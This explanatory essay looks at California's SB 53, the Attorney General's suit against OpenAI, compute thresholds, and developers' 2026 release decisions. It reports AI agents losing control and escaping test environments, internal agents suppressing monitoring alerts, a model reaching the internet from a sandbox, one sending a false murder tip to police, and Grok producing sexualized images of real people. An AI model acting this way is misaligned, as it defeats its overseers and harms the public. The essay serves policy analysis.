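OpenAI asked California for a stricter law on 22 August. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that the company proposed requiring developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could bypass another organization's security and expose its confidential information. OpenAI also wanted stronger cybersecurity throughout a model's development. These duties would go further than disclosure by requiring developers to act safely, but the proposal as quoted would not require them to tell the state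 what the monitoring finds.

OpenAI opposed SB 1047 in 2024. In an August 2025 letter to Governor Newsom, it asked him to imagine how hard the Space Race would have been if California had burdened its aerospace industry with rules that slowed innovation. But the letter never mentioned SB 53 by name, as Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados tras el incidente* points out. The company may therefore have changed its emphasis more than its position on that bill, although The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* presents the change as a reversal.

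Newsom also took up the reporting gap in his September order on AI, which directed state agencies to propose ways to extend incident reports to "a range of loss-of-control incidents", according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The legislature would have to change the Act to require this.

### Why California sued under older laws

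On 16 November, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the company knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards, missed or ignored signs that its agents had escaped, and misled the public about its precautions. It also alleges that OpenAI told his office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that the company reported these cases itself and that they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

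The state also accuses OpenAI of frustrating its investigation. It claims the company answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, and refused to describe every incident it knew of. The state had not already received those details under SB 53, although the law requires developers to send confidential summaries of the risks from internal use.

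The complaint's title page cites two laws, California's Unfair Competition Law and the law of public nuisance, but not SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the state argues that OpenAI's assurances about strict controls and constant oversight were misleading. Public nuisance law covers conduct that harms a community or a considerable number of people. On this claim, the state argues that the danger to businesses, public bodies and internet users outweighs the social value of unsafe testing.

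The remedies probably explain much of this choice. SB 53 lets the Attorney General seek a penalty for a developer's violations, but not a court order requiring the developer to test its models more safely. The older laws allow such orders, and Bonta wants a judge to order changes in OpenAI's practices and make the company give up any profits from the alleged misconduct.

SB 53 would also have been harder to apply. The state did not consider the break-in a reportable incident, so Bonta would have had to show that OpenAI broke its published framework or made misleading statements about catastrophic risk. He does allege that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies". Some outside experts had raised a similar question in July, doubting whether OpenAI had properly put in place its safeguards against misalignment for large-scale internal use (Fortune, 2026). The Midas Project had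 asked about the same kind of protection in February. A breach of SB 53 could still become part of the case, because a business practice that breaks another statute can count as "unlawful" under the Unfair Competition Law.

The penalty for each violation is smaller, at $2,500 per defendant. If a court counted 80 losses of control against both named OpenAI entities, the total would be $400,000, less than half the maximum for a single violation of SB 53. But courts can count each misleading statement as a separate violation. In 2020 a California judge fined Johnson & Johnson $344 million under this law and a related one on advertising. The judge counted about 275,000 misleading communications in its marketing of pelvic implants, at $1,250 each. An appeals court later reduced the total to $302 million.

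OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) quotes him as saying the company has published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and worked constructively with the Attorney General. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar failures soon after OpenAI did. METR has told Congress that many frontier developers rely mainly on other AI systems to watch the models they test, according to CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026). This may help OpenAI argue that its precautions were normal for the industry, though normal precautions can still be inadequate.

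The state bases part of its case on what OpenAI published, including an October report that agents inside the company had suppressed monitoring alerts. When disclosure is voluntary, a developer that publishes such findings gives its opponents evidence and attracts more attention than one that stays quiet. Arnold and Llerena warned of this in July. Requiring every company to report the same kinds of events would remove much of the advantage of staying quiet.

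If Bonta wins, a court could change how OpenAI tests its next models, which might prevent harm before a release. The court's power to do this would come from laws that California had long before it regulated AI.

### Capable models below the computing threshold

SB 53 does not cover every model from a company it regulates. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (4 December 2026) that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Some of those models advanced the state of the art. Kaplan credits better algorithms with most of the recent growth in what models can do.

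SB 53's main duties do not cover models trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. A developer need not publish a transparency report for such a model, apply its framework to it or report an incident involving it. Training one larger model makes Anthropic a frontier developer, but its smaller models remain exempt from these duties. New York and Illinois use the same threshold, so their laws will have the same gap when they take effect.

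The gap may be somewhat narrower than in Kaplan's figures. The Act also counts the computing power used for fine-tuning and other major changes, so a developer that builds a new model on an older one must add together the computing power used for both. Kaplan may not have counted it the same way.

Outsiders usually cannot work out whether SB 53 covers a model, because a transparency report need not state how much computing power the developer used. Kaplan says public estimates of that figure for Claude have typically been too high. A watchdog may therefore accuse a company of breaking SB 53 over a model that the Act never covered. OpenAI has not publicly answered the Midas Project by arguing that the Act didn't cover its model, but another developer could make that argument.

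Anthropic publishes system cards for its models anyway, so its customers may have lost little so far. The threshold matters more for a company that would stop publishing if it could. It also limits what any reform of incident reporting could achieve. Even if California made every loss of control reportable, it could still receive no reports about smaller models. These might well include Claude Haiku 4.5, which sent a false murder tip to the Philadelphia police.

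The European threshold of 10²⁵ operations should cover many of these models, and the Commission can also designate a model below it. But a lower threshold only delays the point at which models with a given ability fall below it. If the computing power needed for that ability halves every eight months, it falls to a tenth in a little over two years. A model as capable as one that needed 10²⁶ operations at the start of that period would then need 10²⁵, which is the European threshold.

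An earlier version of SB 53 would have let the Attorney General adjust the Act's definitions by regulation. The legislature removed that power, according to the California State Assembly analysis, so only the legislature can now change the threshold. The state's technology department has to recommend any updates to the definitions by 1 January 2027, less than a month after Kaplan's post. The spending test that Ball and Ramakrishnan proposed would cover a company of Anthropic's size regardless of how much computing power it used to train each model.

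### Releases that developers restricted or changed

Developers held models back and wrote new safety documents in 2026, but it is much harder to show that they did so because of a disclosure law.

The *Frontier Governance Framework* is the clearest product of regulation. OpenAI describes it as a public document "focused on specific regulatory obligations". It reflects EU rules as well as California's SB 53. Its four risk categories are the ones in the EU's code of practice, and one of them, harmful manipulation, is not among the catastrophic risks in SB 53. The framework contains a promise specific enough for the Midas Project to check, but it has not visibly changed a release so far.

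KQED reports that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all loosened other promises in the same period, weakening or dropping commitments to pause development if they came close to certain dangers. This may be because enforceable promises make companies more cautious about promising. Competition could equally explain it, as no company wants to be the only one that has to stop.

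OpenAI changed how it released GPT-5.3-Codex after rating it High under its Preparedness Framework. Fortune (2026) reported in February that the company monitored use automatically and limited the more advanced cyber abilities to trusted users. This is good evidence that a written framework can affect a release. But OpenAI had adopted the framework voluntarily, years before SB 53, so it might have done the same without the law.

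In July OpenAI also paused work on an unreleased model that had escaped a test environment and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub. Diario TI reports that after the Hugging Face break-in, the company suspended some work on frontier models and slowed some training while it checked its safeguards. Goryachev, in a personal blog post, describes a similar pause in internal work on Astra that fell short of a new security standard. Accidents and the company's own assessments seem to have caused these delays. OpenAI released Astra in September, about six weeks after it admitted the break-in.

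In April, Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software, including in every major operating system and web browser, and that it would not offer the model to the general public. It gave access to about fifty companies and other organizations that maintain important software, so they could repair their systems before attackers had an equally capable tool. A researcher had challenged an early version to get out of an isolated system and send a message. According to KQED, it did so and then reached the wider internet on its own.

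Anthropic appears to have prevented, or at least postponed, a dangerous release. It gave the danger of misuse as its reason and did not mention a legal duty. It wrote in the system card that its Responsible Scaling Policy, the safety policy it has published since 2023, had not required the restriction. The prospect of publishing an alarming report on a model that anyone could buy may still have influenced the decision. But Anthropic was publishing such reports before any law required them, so it would probably have faced the same prospect without SB 53.

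A government used export controls to block Anthropic's models in June. Neither case shows that the disclosure law stopped a release, though both show that someone could stop one.

Publicity came too late to prevent the harm from Grok, the chatbot made by xAI. Around the turn of the year, users of the social network X began asking Grok to edit photographs of real women, and some children, to make them appear undressed or nearly undressed. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok had produced about 3 million sexualized images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that seemed to show children.

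SB 53 took effect during this episode and made no apparent difference. xAI's published framework concentrated on weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, which are close to the dangers the Act covers. The images harmed people one at a time and did not fit the Act's definition of a catastrophic risk. xAI could have followed its framework fully and still released the feature.

Grok was posting many of the images in public, so people could discover the problem without a filing. On 9 January xAI limited image generation on X to paying subscribers. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok over the next two days, and regulators in Britain and California opened investigations. On 14 January the company said it would stop Grok on X from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing. Public anger and official pressure came at the same time, so their effects are hard to separate, but xAI announced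 the stricter limit after the blocks and the first investigation.

### Evidence that would show prevention

Showing that a disclosure law prevented a harmful release would require a record of what the developer planned before it considered the filing. Good evidence would be, for example, a dated plan to release a model on 1 March, a draft transparency report describing a serious weakness, and a message from a manager postponing the launch because customers or the Attorney General would read about the weakness. The developer would also have had to fix the weakness or cancel the release, since merely rewriting the report would show only that the law had changed the wording.

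Companies seldom publish such records. A developer has little reason to announce that it nearly released something dangerous, and it may prefer to credit its own caution rather than the law, so the lack of a public example is weak evidence that the law prevented nothing. Employees could disclose an example, or one could emerge from *California v. OpenAI* if the state obtains internal messages about how managers weighed the company's published promises against its schedule. Those messages could also show that the law failed to prevent a release, for example because the company reinterpreted its framework to let it go ahead.

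Kaplan's disclosure also suggests comparing models that SB 53 covers with models from the same developers that it does not. Researchers could check whether the covered models changed more after January 2026. Suppose a developer increased its testing from 40 to 60 days for each covered model and from 30 to 35 days for each of the others. The law's estimated effect would be the difference between the two increases, or 15 extra days of testing per covered model.

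A researcher would first need each model's training compute, which SB 53 does not make public. Larger models may also have become more dangerous over the year, in which case a careful developer would have tested them for longer even without the law. If a developer treated both groups alike, the law may have had no effect, or the company may have found it simpler to apply the law's requirements to everything it built. Interviews and internal guidelines might show which explanation is right.

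The incident totals due from California in 2027 will be of limited use, because a total of zero could mean that the models were safe, that developers failed to report incidents, or that the incidents fell below the reporting threshold, as the Hugging Face break-in did. To learn more, the state could ask each developer for a confidential list of the releases it had delayed, restricted or cancelled in the past year, with the documents that explain why. Officials could then check whether the danger was real and whether the duty to publish was a factor in the decision.
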